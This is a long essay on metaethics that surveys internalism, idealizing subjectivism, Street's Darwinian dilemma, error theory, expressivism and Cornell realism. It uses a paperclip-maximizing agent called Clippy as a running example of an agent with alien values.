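Hume's followers don't say that people have reason to do whatever they want. In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), Bernard Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and thinks a bottle contains gin, but it contains petrol. The man wants to mix the stuff with tonic and drink it. Williams says the man has no reason to, because he would lose the desire if he knew what was in the bottle.

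According to Williams, you have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could take you from your existing motives to the conclusion that you should do it. He counts loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and habits of evaluation as motives, as well as ordinary desires. Deliberation can also change your motives. For example, you may stop wanting a job when you vividly picture what it would be like.

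Williams calls reasons of this kind internal. An external reason would apply to a person whatever his motives were. His example is Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character whose family insists that he has a reason to join the army because his ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no amount of deliberation would make him want it. Williams thinks a reason must be able to explain why someone acts, so he asks how Owen could come to act on this one. If Owen reasoned his way to it from motives he already had, the reason was internal. Otherwise, Williams cannot see how reasoning could have given him the new motive. He suspects that talk of external reasons is often bluff.

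In a later essay, Williams describes a man who treats his wife badly and doesn't care. Williams is willing to call the man selfish and brutal, but denies that the man must therefore have a reason to treat her better. Similarly, the bystander can call Clippy callous without supposing that it has overlooked a reason.

Korsgaard replied in 1986 that Williams's requirement does not rule out moral reasons for everyone. If some sound reasoning could lead any agent to be moral, every agent would have an internal reason to be moral. Williams could accept this and still ask what that reasoning is. Parfit and Scanlon reject the requirement itself, since they think a fact can count in favour of an act even for someone whom no deliberation would move.

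### Lewis on what we would desire to desire

David Lewis gave a similar account of value in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). He first distinguishes valuing something from wanting it. An addict may crave a drug and hate himself for craving it. Lewis says he desires the drug but doesn't value it, because to value something is to desire to desire it.

People can also value things they know little about, so Lewis adds a condition. Something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. The bystander would have to imagine clearly and in detail what it would be like for the child to live and for the child to die. If she and people like her would then desire to desire that the child live, the child's life is a value.

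Firth's ideal observer was supposed to give one verdict for everybody, but the "we" in Lewis's definition refers to the speaker and others with similar dispositions, and he left open how many people that includes. It presumably doesn't include Clippy, which could imagine the child's death perfectly and still have no desire to care about it. Lewis admitted that his definition falls short of what some people want from the word "value". He thought that strictly speaking nothing may deserve the name, but that what we would value on full acquaintance deserves it well enough for ordinary purposes.

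### Street's constructivism

Sharon Street begins with an agent's judgements about reasons. Her 2008 definition, which Guardo quotes in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, is that a fact is a reason for an agent A if the judgement that it is one "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of A's other judgments about reasons". On this definition, surviving the scrutiny makes the fact a reason, rather than revealing that it already was one.

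The resulting ordering can differ from the agent's current opinion. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, gives the example of someone who believes that a stranger's membership of another group is a reason to treat that stranger worse. If he would lose this belief once he had brought all his judgements into balance with each other and with the facts (reflective equilibrium), then he is mistaken by the standard of his own values.

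The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* lists Street's view as a Humean variety of constructivism, alongside Kantian ones. Like Korsgaard, Street thinks reasons depend on the standpoint of someone who values things. Unlike Korsgaard, she doesn't think morality can be derived from that standpoint without assuming some particular values. Clippy's judgement that it should keep the line running passes Street's test because it fits with everything else Clippy values.

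### The Darwinian dilemma

Street argues from evolution against realism about all value, including morality. Her first premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on our evaluative attitudes, which include desires and feelings of approval as well as considered judgements. Creatures that took danger to their lives as a reason to go ahead, or felt called on to attack their offspring, would leave few descendants. People nearly everywhere think that survival is worth pursuing, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness, as we would expect if natural selection had shaped their attitudes.

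Street thinks people inherit simple tendencies rather than moral opinions. An example is a chimpanzee's sense that a threat to its young calls for a response. Once people could reflect, these tendencies shaped their moral judgments. If we had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that killing another man's children was the thing to do. Street calls the details speculative and claims only that if the evolutionary story is roughly right, realists have something to explain. They believe in moral truths that don't depend on our attitudes, so they have to say whether those truths are related to the way selection shaped our attitudes.

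Suppose realists deny any relation between moral truths and the evolutionary forces that shaped our values. Then, Street says, letting evolution shape our values was like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which could arrive only by luck. Realists may answer that people have corrected their values by reasoning. Street agrees that reflection has changed our values a great deal, but points out that we can assess one moral judgement only by relying on others. If our moral judgements are unreliable as a whole, using some to assess others won't help. These realists must therefore conclude that most of our moral beliefs are probably false, or else believe in an astonishing coincidence.

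Moral realists who think evolution led us towards moral truths would naturally propose that our ancestors survived partly because they could detect those truths, as cheetahs survived because they could run fast. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis. Its rival is the adaptive link account, on which moral judgements helped our ancestors by getting them to respond usefully to their circumstances, much as a reflex pulls a hand off a hot surface. Parents who judged that they should care for their children tended to do so, and more of their children survived as a result. This explanation works whether or not the judgement was true.

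She thinks the adaptive link account is better by the usual scientific standards. It assumes less, and it is clearer about how the judgements helped our ancestors survive. Noticing a fire helps you survive because the fire can burn you, but an irreducible moral truth can't harm you if you fail to notice it. The account also explains more, such as why people tend to favour their own group over outsiders, which many of them now think is wrong. A realist can hardly say that people have this tendency because they detected a moral truth.

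Street's constructivism avoids the dilemma by reversing the order of explanation. Selection and other causes gave us our starting values, and what is valuable for us depends on how those values hold up when we judge each by the others. So it is no surprise that evolution made us think broken bones are bad and that we are right.

### How a realist can reply

Some realists defend the tracking account. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to it are flawed. The better reply doesn't rely on tracking. Enoch, for example, suggests that evolution selected for survival, which happens to be good. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, divides the reply into two cases. If pain is usually bad and pleasure usually good, evolution has pushed us toward a true belief, because it made us dislike pain and think it bad. If not, much of what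 we believe about value is false, and realists should accept the sceptical conclusion. Either way, Skarsaune says, the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts realists already had about moral knowledge.

Street answers that replies of this kind assume what is in question. A realist who says that survival or pleasure is good is relying on one of the judgements that evolution gave us. Realists can compare this with trusting our senses, but the comparison is imperfect, because the explanation of why people believe there is a table in the room includes the table, whereas Street's explanation of why people think pain is bad doesn't include pain's badness.

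Clippy could likewise reply that paperclips matter and that its makers, by a happy accident, built it to think so. Skarsaune's argument shows that realists can believe in evolution without contradicting themselves, but it gives them no way to show that evolution, rather than Clippy's makers, happened to produce true beliefs about what matters. Street's argument, though, is about what we could know and how we could explain that knowledge. Independent moral truths could exist even if all of us had missed them.

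Street considers pain the hardest case for her own view. She argues that realists must choose between two accounts of it. If pain is a sensation that people happen to dislike, then a patient whose medicine made him enjoy the sensation would still have a reason to stop it, which she finds implausible. If disliking the sensation is part of what makes it pain, then its badness depends on an attitude. Realists such as Parfit can accept this, since the dislike is a feeling, and still deny that its badness comes from anyone *judging* it bad. But this part of the dispute concerns only whether the child's pain gives the child a reason to escape from the rollers. Whether it gives Clippy a reason to stop the rollers is a separate question, and a harder one for the realist.

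### Two agents and an empty planet

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) says that a view of this kind, which he calls idealizing subjectivism, has been something like his best guess in metaethics. On this view, something is valuable relative to you if, and because, you would have certain attitudes toward it if you were better informed and had reflected better.

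The view answers the physics form of the "really better" objection by assuming only that some creatures care about things. It also offers an answer to a person who wonders why she should follow her own ordering. She would go on caring about the child however much she learned and reflected, so the ordering is not imposed on her from outside, as the rules of a game she never agreed to play would be.

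But Clippy can say the same about paperclips. In a separate essay on moral authority, Carlsmith imagines that you and Clippy both come upon an empty planet. You want to fill it with flourishing, love and beauty, and Clippy wants to fill it with paperclips. Neither of you will compromise, so you fight. If subjectivism is correct, this fight, described impartially, is no different from one between Clippy and Staply, a machine that maximizes staples. Each side is trying to create the world it wants, and nothing besides the two sides favours either.

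Someone who dislikes this result may try to avoid it by arguing that "good" refers rigidly to whatever our actual attitudes pick out. On this reading, the word keeps the same reference when we talk about situations where our attitudes are different, so saving children would be good even if we had all come to prefer paperclips. Yudkowsky's account of "right" as a name for one fixed computation works this way.

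Street replies that other creatures can make the same move. If Clippy's people fix the reference of their word "good" by their own attitudes, they can truly say, in their language, that making paperclips would still be "good" even if they lost interest in it. They and we would both speak truly without contradicting each other, and no standard independent of both sides would determine whose word is better. Street therefore does not count such views as realist. Lewis also saw that the move leaves the worry in place. He noted that people might have had quite different dispositions, and that if they had fixed the reference of "value" the way we do, they would have meant different things by it.

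Rigid reference should still reassure people who fear that subjectivism makes morality depend on our moods, but it doesn't help someone who wanted one side in the fight for the planet to be right.

### The coherent Caligula

Clippy is so strange that its lack of moral reasons may not bother anyone. Allan Gibbard's example of an ideally coherent Caligula is more disturbing. This Caligula wants only to make other people suffer as much as possible. He has made no factual mistakes, his aims do not conflict, and he would want the same thing after any amount of reflection. On Street's view, he has most reason to torture people.

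She accepts this in her 2009 article *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. The title refers to Parfit's imagined man who doesn't mind agony on future Tuesdays, a case that *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reads differently. She thinks the conclusion sounds worse than it is because we picture an ordinary cruel man, who probably also wants friendship or respect, or would feel shame if he saw himself clearly, and so has reasons to stop. Without any of those desires or that capacity for shame, he would be much more like an alien. Everyone else would also still have reasons to resist him and lock him up.

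The reply makes the verdict easier to accept, but only if we agree that a creature so unlike us has no reason to spare its victims, and a realist denies this. A subjectivist can soften the conclusion a little more by following Williams and calling Caligula cruel and his acts wrong. But these words would describe him by our standards, without implying that he has any reason to meet those standards.

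### The men in the alley

In his essay on authority, Carlsmith asks whether a subjectivist can say enough about ordinary human cruelty. In his example, a group of bored men go looking for trouble and find a homeless man sleeping in an alley. They push him down, laugh at him, and push him down again when he tries to run. One of them breaks his rib, and another beats him with a plastic crate. Carlsmith imagines coming upon them and telling them to stop.

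Carlsmith doesn't think he would be telling the men about his preferences, threatening them, or pointing out that they would regret the beating if they understood themselves better, even if that were true. He once heard a subjectivist say that what the Nazis did was wrong because they were really after a sense of security and, with better information, would have pursued it differently. He doubts that our condemnation of the Nazis depends on whether this is true.

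Carlsmith describes the difference using Hobbes's distinction between counsel and command. If Bob refuses chemotherapy that would serve his own aims, you can advise him to have it, but his mistake doesn't normally entitle you to order him to. The victim of the men in the alley, however, seems to have the authority to demand that they stop, and so does anyone who stands with him. Carlsmith draws here on Stephen Darwall, who thinks that moral obligation is essentially a matter of the demands people have the standing to make of each other.

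Carlsmith thinks that objective values would not be enough to handle this case either. Suppose it is objectively true that only pleasure matters and that everyone should maximize it. You could then correctly tell the men that they were failing to maximize pleasure, but you would still only be advising them. A realist would also have to explain how a truth about which outcomes are best gives one person the standing to make demands of another. Carlsmith allows that objective values might be part of an explanation, but if he is right, subjectivism's trouble with authority is not a decisive reason to prefer realism.

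Carlsmith's own tentative suggestion appeals to cooperation. Agents that care about very different things, perhaps even paperclips and pleasure, all lose if they constantly fight and destroy each other's work. Many of them therefore have reason to commit to norms that give each one room to pursue its own ends. When you tell the men to stop, you are doing more than imposing your private wishes. You speak for norms like these, and you treat the men as members of a community that can be expected to keep them. His *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024) returns to how people should treat agents with different values.

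Whom the norms protect depends on why agents have reason to accept them. If agents accept them because they gain from cooperating, the norms protect those who have something to offer or who can fight back, and the homeless man has little to offer his attackers. A Clippy strong enough to take the whole planet might gain nothing by sharing it. Carlsmith mentions that agents might choose the norms behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing whether they would be strong or weak. That would protect the weak, but Clippy would need a reason to abide by a choice made in ignorance when it knows that it is strong.

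Carlsmith himself says that the appeal to cooperation doesn't really capture his reaction to the beating, which feels more as though God were roaring in anger. He also imagines someone much wiser telling him that non-naturalism is true after all, and asking whether part of him hadn't known it all along when he thought about cruelty like this. He thinks this is unlikely, and doesn't want to pretend that a view is true because it fits how he feels.

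### Why the idealized self should count

Every view in this family relies on an improved version of the agent, who knows the relevant facts or has thought everything through. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), Enoch asks what entitles subjectivists to rely on this improved agent. We usually prefer the opinion of someone in good conditions because it is more likely to be true. If you want to know the time, for example, you ask someone with an accurate watch. Realists can give the same reason for listening to people who are calm and well informed. But subjectivists say that the improved agent's attitudes *make* things valuable, so there is no independent truth for those attitudes to match. Enoch suspects that subjectivists idealize only because their theory would give silly results otherwise.

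Subjectivists have a good answer for some cases. The man with the petrol wanted gin, so correcting his belief helps him get what he wanted. Carlsmith gives the example of Alfred, who wants his puppy Doggo to be happy and doesn't know that Doggo is an unconscious robot. Alfred would stop caring about Doggo's happiness if he knew the truth, and this seems to be because of what he already cares about.

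But idealization usually has to do more than correct such mistakes. Harriet has a sadistic desire for her co-worker to suffer, and wishes she didn't have it. An idealized Harriet would presumably lose the sadistic desire, but her wish to lose it is also just a desire, and someone has to explain why it should take priority. Clippy doesn't have this problem. If its makers wrote "maximize paperclips" in one part of its program, we could read its values there without asking what a better Clippy would want. Human values are a mix of conflicting desires, intuitions and habits, and idealization is supposed to turn them into something as definite as Clippy's goal.

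### Which idealized self?

Full information is the most natural standard for choosing an idealization, but Carlsmith argues that it is far more demanding than it sounds. A being that knew everything relevant might need a brain the size of a galaxy. He imagines meeting such a version of himself, "galaxy Joe", who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. Galaxy Joe can't explain their appeal beyond saying they are a bit like happiness, and perhaps like abstract jazz. When Carlsmith leans toward a world of happy puppies instead, galaxy Joe tells him this would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious that Carlsmith can't, or he may have become as alien as a paperclip maximizer. Subjectivists can't decide between these possibilities by asking whether his values are true.

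Information can also change people in ways they don't welcome. Suppose a novel with no falsehoods or bad arguments turns most of its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. Whether she "really" values egoism or altruism may then depend on whether her idealized self has read the book. Dai's worry about the order in which people hear moral arguments applies here too, since two versions of her could learn the same facts in different orders and end up with different values.

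She could instead choose the procedure based on her present attitudes, but she may be as undecided about procedures as she is about everything else. This would also make her present opinion about procedures infallible, even if she preferred one that would keep her ignorant. If we say that she should use the procedure her idealized self would choose, we need to specify which idealized self. We can't pick one just because it approves of the process that produced it, since a person brainwashed into maximizing paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing.

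These problems may matter little when the choice is between a child and a heap of paperclips. Carlsmith expects that nearly all plausible idealized versions of himself would agree that he shouldn't devote his life to eating bricks or torturing cats, and the bystander can expect at least as much agreement about the child. Where the versions disagree, she could accept that her values leave the question open. The clear cases would still be clear, just as some people are clearly bald even though nobody can say exactly how much hair is too much to count as bald.

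Carlsmith ends up closer to existentialism. A friend of his was upset that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books. Carlsmith answers that the friend would be free to reject that self, because what you would value under certain conditions is one more fact about you, and you still have to decide what to do about it. This removes the friend's fear, but it also weakens one of the main attractions of idealizing, its explanation of how people could be wrong about what matters to them. If the friend can overrule his idealized self, it is unclear what he would be getting wrong by doing so. Carlsmith thinks some of these choices create a standard rather than conform to one, and he admits he has not worked out how such a choice could avoid being arbitrary.

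## The answer that nothing is really better, or that "really" describes nothing

If some of our choices create standards instead of conforming to them, perhaps the word "really" describes no fact. Error theorists and expressivists both think so. When the bystander says that saving the child is really better, error theorists think she is trying to state a fact and failing, whereas expressivists think she isn't trying to state one.

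### Mackie's argument from queerness

J. L. Mackie set out error theory in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). He argued that objective values would be "queer", or unlike anything else in the universe, because they would have a demand built into them. In outline, the argument runs:

1. A positive moral claim, such as "Clippy ought to stop the line", implies that Clippy has a reason to stop the line whatever it wants.
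2. There are no reasons of this kind.
3. So this claim is false, and so is every other positive moral claim.

Jonas Olson defends the argument in a chapter of the collection Brady edited. He finds categorical reasons strange, meaning reasons that an agent has regardless of its desires, aims, roles and activities. Many critics took Mackie's complaint to be that moral facts would have to motivate everyone who noticed them. Olson doesn't rely on this claim, since many philosophers deny that moral facts would have that power.

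Olson has no objection to reasons that come with a game or a role. A soldier has a reason to obey a general, even if he doesn't want to, but this only means that obeying is part of a soldier's role. Olson could also agree that Clippy breaks the rules of human morality, but he denies that Clippy has a categorical reason to follow them.

Realists often reply that mathematical facts are as strange as moral facts. Olson answers that numbers may be puzzling, but facts about them don't give anyone a categorical reason to act. For example, the fact that 13 is prime gives nobody such a reason to build a heap of 13 pebbles.

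To support the second premise, Olson argues, much as Street does, that evolution can explain moral beliefs without moral facts. He adds that most people feel distress when they see others suffer. Someone might object that she is more certain that torturing children is wrong than of any philosophical argument. Olson replies that his explanation predicts her certainty, because moral norms are so important to people who live together. If he is right, her certainty is weak evidence for moral facts, though it is not evidence against them.

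Stephen Finlay rejects the first premise. He thinks every moral claim is relative to some end, even when the speaker doesn't mention it. On his view, "Clippy ought to stop the line" means roughly that stopping it would serve an end such as protecting life, which is true. Olson replies that this doesn't fit people's most basic moral claims. A utilitarian who says that maximizing happiness is the correct standard doesn't just mean that it is correct relative to itself, because every standard is correct relative to itself. Olson's reply seems right about anyone who asks what is *really* better, because that person is trying to ask about more than what serves a given end. It is less clear that everyone who calls an act wrong means more than that it works against some end.

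Olson argues that error theory does not imply that Clippy may do as it likes. If "keeping the line running is wrong" is false, then keeping it running is not wrong, but it doesn't follow that it is permitted. People who call an act "not wrong" are usually speaking from within some moral code, so listeners take them to mean that the code permits it. An error theorist can cancel that suggestion by adding that the act is not permitted either, because no act has any moral status. So error theorists reject every ranking of the child's life and the paperclips, including the one on which they are equally good.

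### Reasons for belief

Error theorists offer evidence for their view, and evidence seems to give people a reason to believe something whether they want to or not. In *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument*, Zhou and Borchert (2023) set out the objection that reasons for belief exist and are categorical, so categorical reasons exist and Mackie's second premise is false.

Olson denies that reasons for belief are categorical. Suppose you believe that the wire is brittle, and that if it is brittle it will snap. You then have a reason to believe that it will snap or else to give up one of your other beliefs. Olson takes this to mean only that doing so is correct according to a rule of inference. The reason applies to you as a reasoner, much as the reason to obey orders applies to someone as a soldier. He says the same about the principle that we should prefer simpler theories, which his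 own argument uses. In *Moral and Epistemic Error Theory* (2018), he rejects the claim that there are moral reasons if and only if there are epistemic reasons. According to Zhou and Borchert, he now bases the norms of belief on the function of beliefs.

They object that a genuine reason doesn't disappear when someone lacks a particular desire or role, as it would if it depended on one. Someone who doesn't care about the truth or about being a good reasoner still seems to have a reason to believe that a bridge is unsafe when the evidence shows it is. Olson can accept that she has no categorical reason to believe it. But then, if she ignores his case for error theory, he can say that she has broken a rule of reasoning, but not that she had a categorical reason to accept his conclusion.

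Christopher Cowie tries to save error theory by making an exception for reasons for belief. He accepts that they are categorical and strange, but thinks we must believe in them because denying them is self-defeating, whereas denying moral reasons is not. Zhou and Borchert compare him to Alice, who disbelieves in ghosts and ghouls because she thinks nothing spooky exists. If science convinces her that ghosts exist, she can no longer reject ghouls merely because they are spooky. Likewise, once Cowie accepts strange reasons for belief, he needs some argument against moral reasons other than their strangeness. Cosker-Rowland (2016), in *Rescuing Companions in Guilt Arguments*, argues that moral and epistemic reasons are instances of fundamentally the same relation, which makes it harder to treat the two cases differently.

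The remaining option is to give up both. In *Why Jonas Olson Cannot Believe the Error Theory Either*, Streumer (2016) agrees with Olson that error theory must cover all irreducible normativity, but thinks that nobody can believe such a theory. It might still be true, though it would be odd to recommend it.

A similar problem arises for reasons to take the means to one's ends. Olson says that these reduce to facts about what leads to what. Clippy's reason to order wire is then just the fact that wire will help it make more paperclips, and the bystander's reason to stop the line is just the fact that stopping it will save the child, which she wants to do. On this account, Clippy and the bystander have the same kind of reason, and neither has a categorical reason to want something else.

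### Whether "irreducible normativity" means anything

Olson thinks that claims about categorical reasons are meaningful but false. Lukas Gloor, in his essays on moral anti-realism, doubts that the idea of irreducible normativity is clear enough to be false. He asks us to imagine "super-reasons", which make certain acts things we ought to do, though we have no idea which acts. For all we know, we have a super-reason to clap our hands three times every Friday, and it is hard to see why anyone should care about such reasons.

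Realists use examples to explain what they mean by irreducible reasons, such as Parfit's claim that we always have a reason to want to avoid agony. But almost everyone already accepts this claim, including people who don't believe in irreducible reasons. For the concept to add anything, it must also apply to controversial cases such as abortion, and people will extend the obvious examples to those cases in different ways. Similarly, two children who learn the word "game" from different examples may later disagree about whether some new activity is a game, and no further fact shows which of them is right. By contrast, anyone who knows some chemistry can use the formula H₂O to tell whether a new sample is water. Gloor thinks realists need something comparable, an account of what distinguishes the correct principles from the rest.

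Parfit's view suggests a reply. He held that the concept of a reason is indefinable, like the concept of possibility, and that we can explain it only by getting people to think thoughts that use it. Philosophers who disagree about whether time travel is possible still mean the same thing by "possible". Silly examples don't show that the concept is empty either. We can reject the idea that a good friend must like purple and still know what a good friend is.

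This is a fair answer to the charge that an indefinable word has no meaning. It doesn't meet the harder part of Gloor's challenge, which is to explain how two people who extend Parfit's examples in different ways could still be talking about the same thing. Gloor concedes that some versions of irreducible normativity, perhaps including Parfit's, may survive his criticism.

### Judging as planning

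Expressivists ask what state of mind a person is in when she thinks "Clippy ought to stop the line," rather than what would make that thought true. Allan Gibbard argues in *Thinking How to Live* (2003) that this state of mind is a plan. On his view, to judge that an act is the thing to do in a situation is to plan to do it if one is in that situation.

A plan can cover situations that the planner will never face. The bystander plans not to keep the line running if she is at Clippy's controls, with Clippy's knowledge and even Clippy's love of paperclips. She may doubt that she would carry out the plan if she became like Clippy, but a smoker can also plan to refuse a cigarette while expecting to give in. Clippy plans to keep the line running in the same situation. Their plans conflict, so they disagree even though they agree about every physical fact.

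An old objection concerns sentences that contain a moral claim without asserting it. Someone can accept "if Clippy ought to stop the line, the foreman ought to help" without having decided whether Clippy ought to stop it. "Clippy ought to stop the line" doesn't express a plan here, but it must mean the same as it does on its own. Otherwise we couldn't use the two sentences together to infer that the foreman ought to help.

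Gibbard solves this by pairing each complete way the world might be, *w*, with a complete plan for every situation, *h*. A judgement rules out some of the pairs (*w*, *h*):

- "Clippy ought to stop the line" rules out every pair in which *h* does not include stopping it in Clippy's situation.
- "If Clippy ought to stop the line, the foreman ought to help" rules out every pair in which *h* includes Clippy's stopping it but not the foreman's helping.

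In every pair that both judgements allow, *h* includes the foreman's helping, so the conclusion follows. Factual judgements also rule out pairs, by eliminating some worlds, so people can reason with facts and plans together. The solution assumes that planning to do something and planning not to do it are inconsistent in the way that contradictory beliefs are. Gibbard takes disagreement in plan as a starting point, but critics say he should have explained it.

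Brady describes a further problem, which Cian Dorr raised. Suppose the bystander believes that if the factory is doing wrong, the authorities will close it. She then comes to disapprove of the factory and infers that it will close. If her moral judgement is only an attitude, she seems to have based a belief about the future on something like a wish. Mark Schroeder argues in the same collection that neither Enoch's nor Lenman's solution is particularly plausible, and that expressivists need a better account of evidence and justification.

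### "It is really wrong"

In his work on quasi-realism, Simon Blackburn tries to show that an expressivist can say that cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it, and mean it, without believing in moral facts of the kind Mackie attacked. In one of his examples, a person says that kicking dogs would be wrong even if we enjoyed it and thought it fine. She is imagining a world where we have those attitudes and disapproving of what people do there. She disapproves because the kick hurts the dog, which our approval would not change. Her claim that the wrongness doesn't depend on our attitudes is therefore itself a moral judgement.

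Blackburn treats "true" in the same way. Saying it is true that cruelty is wrong just repeats that cruelty is wrong. Someone who says it is *really* wrong speaks more firmly and conveys that she would keep the judgement even if her mood or her society's opinions changed, but she is not describing what the universe contains.

This lets expressivists avoid the regress over "really", because on their view "really better" doesn't name an ordering. The bystander can say that saving the child is really better, and give the child's pain as her reason, without first identifying a standard for the phrase to refer to.

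### Can an expressivist call Clippy mistaken?

The bystander can call Clippy mistaken about what to do, because that means rejecting its plan, and she rejects it completely. She can add that Clippy would be mistaken no matter how well informed it was, since her plan for what to do in Clippy's situation doesn't depend on Clippy being ignorant of anything. If Clippy makes plans of the same sort, it can call her mistaken too.

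An expressivist can reply that "neither of them is really right" is not a neutral verdict either. If it is a judgement about what to do, it means being indifferent between the child and the paperclips, which the bystander rejects as firmly as she rejects Clippy's plan. If it only means that physics contains no ranking, she can agree without changing her mind about anything.

The reply shows well that expressivism is not a form of indifference. But a person may accept all of it and still feel that the theory has only restated her conviction when she wanted support for it. Brady notes in the introduction that Gibbard claims expressivism can capture everything non-naturalists want without their metaphysics. William FitzPatrick, a non-naturalist, argues in the collection that expressivism is at a significant disadvantage.

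Andy Egan found a problem with how quasi-realists explain moral error. Blackburn explains "I might be wrong about this" as the thought that my attitude might not survive improvements to my outlook. If an attitude of mine would survive every change I would count as an improvement, then by this test I cannot be wrong to hold it. Yet I can think that Clippy holds an equally stable attitude and is wrong. Each of us would then have a guarantee against deep moral error that we don't extend to anyone else. Quasi-realists can try to explain fallibility another way. The problem matters here because the person who asked may have been worried about her own errors rather than Clippy's.

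### Doing ethics without realism

Carlsmith asks in two essays why anyone who rejects realism should bother with moral philosophy. In one, Carlsmith suggests that ethics is a very general form of deciding what to do, a view close to Gibbard's. But deciding what to do doesn't obviously require general principles. Many people think that it is wrong to let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is all right to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no important moral difference between the two cases. These beliefs are inconsistent, so a realist concludes that one must be false. Someone who thinks there is no moral truth to discover might ignore the inconsistency and buy the suit.

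One answer is that inconsistency costs money. If you prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, someone could charge you a small fee each time to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. You would end up with what you had at the start, but poorer. Carlsmith used to like this argument but now thinks it is weak. Such traders are rare, and becoming consistent means giving up one of three preferences that you really had, which you might care about more than the fees.

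He also doesn't think that a mere taste for consistency is enough. But nobody can act on an outright contradiction, whatever their tastes. For example, nobody can give everyone equal consideration and also give special help to friends. The first benefit of moral philosophy that Carlsmith describes in his other essay is learning which ways of living are possible.

It can also show people what they are already doing. A man who owns slaves but says he treats all men as equals is wrong about himself. It can also help people choose what kind of person to be. Carlsmith imagines that you are eating a pork chop when a friend describes a man who keeps his dog in a crate too small for it to turn over. You are horrified, then remember that farmers keep pigs in much the same way, and notice that the thought of the pigs doesn't upset you. You look into why, and find that you respond only to animals your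 culture has taught you to care about.

You could decide that this is simply what you value, and finish the meal. Carlsmith says you could also look again at what is happening to the pig, and at what upset you about the dog. If you then stop eating pork because pigs suffer, he thinks you do care about pigs, even if you still feel little when you think of them. Your choice partly determines what you value.

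This is a good reason to reflect, at least for people who want to know what they are doing with their lives. Carlsmith admits he has to appeal to some such motivation. But someone could examine himself honestly and still choose to keep owning slaves. Carlsmith concedes that anti-realists have a harder time explaining what it is to get ethics right, and that talk of what we care about seems inadequate when we think of a concentration camp. He also wonders whether an extra realm of moral facts would be adequate.

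### The realist's wager

Some people think that realism is probably false but that they should act as if it were true, because if it is false, nothing matters and they lose nothing by doing so. Parfit expressed the fear behind this reasoning when he wrote that, if naturalism were true, he and other moral philosophers "would have wasted much of our lives".

Carlsmith tests the wager with an angel called Martha, who knows the truth about metaethics and offers you a deal. If there are irreducible normative facts, she will give you a hundred dollars. If there are not, she will burn you, your family and a hundred innocent children alive. Suppose you think there is a 1 percent chance that such facts exist and a 99 percent chance that nothing matters. By the wagerer's reckoning, the deal is worth 0.01 × $100 + 0.99 × 0, or one dollar, so you should take it, but Carlsmith would refuse.

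The result is still strange if you allow that things might matter in a purely natural world. Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance that there are irreducible facts, a 1 percent chance that the world is purely natural and things matter, and an 89 percent chance that nothing matters. Martha now offers you two buttons. The red one saves one life if there are irreducible facts, and the blue one saves *N* lives if there are not. The wagerer values the red button at 0.10 × 1 and the blue one at 0.01 × *N*, so she prefers red unless *N* is at least 10. If *N* is 9, she chooses a 10 percent chance of saving one person over a 90 percent chance of saving nine.

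Carlsmith thinks the wagerer mistakenly treats a world without normative facts as one in which she is indifferent. If there are no such facts, there is no fact that she *should* be indifferent, and she may still care very much whether her family burns. He compares three tribes that protect the same kind of temple. One believes that a god hovers undetectably above its temples, another believes that the god simply is the temples, and the third has stopped believing in the god but loves its temples as much as ever. If people at a meeting consider only what would protect the god, they will let the third tribe's temples burn. The wagerer likewise leaves out what she cares about.

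A defender of the wager could say that without realism she would have no way to work out what matters, so she may as well assume realism is true. This doesn't require her to claim that things matter more if realism is true, but it again assumes that only normative facts could guide her. In Martha's deal, the defender's wish not to see the children burn would be enough to guide her.

The bet also may not make sense. Reducing Suffering's *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails* compares it with praying to an omnibenevolent square circle because the benefits would be enormous if one existed. If irreducible normativity is as confused an idea as Gloor suspects, giving it a small probability and a huge payoff is no more sensible than that prayer. A wagerer can answer that many able philosophers find the idea intelligible, so giving it no probability at all would be overconfident. That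 may justify giving it some probability, but it doesn't justify assuming that nothing is at stake if the idea turns out to be confused.

Carlsmith grants that the wager can help people who would otherwise fall into despair. He would rather they fight for the worlds where realism is true than for none, but he urges them to fight for the other worlds too.

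## Whether one ordering can be singled out among its rivals

Someone who bets on moral realism hopes that, if she is right, there will be facts to guide her. But even if she is right, there might be two sets of such facts, one favouring the child and the other the paperclips. This is the strongest version of the authority form of the "really better" objection, because it no longer relies on any doubt about moral facts. If the bystander's ordering and Clippy's are both fully real, the bystander still has to explain why anyone should follow hers.

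### Boyd's realism and Moral Twin Earth

The trouble is easiest to see in a form of realism that adds nothing to the natural world. In *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), Richard Boyd treats the word "good" much as other philosophers had treated the word "water". People talked about water long before they knew any chemistry, but they were talking about H₂O, because H₂O led them to use the word as they did. Boyd thinks that "good" likewise refers to whatever natural property regulates people's use of the word over time. He takes this property to be a cluster of things that meet human needs, such as friendship and cooperation, and that tend to support one another.

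Philosophers call this view Cornell realism, after the university where Boyd taught. It holds that people can investigate goodness and be wrong about it. Boyd can also answer Moore's open question argument with the example of water.

The comparison with water raises a difficulty. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. McPherson (2018) explains in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity* that a theory like Boyd's implies that the word "water" refers to XYZ on that planet, because XYZ regulates its use there. If someone on Twin Earth says "water is not H₂O", she isn't contradicting a chemist on Earth who says "water is H₂O".

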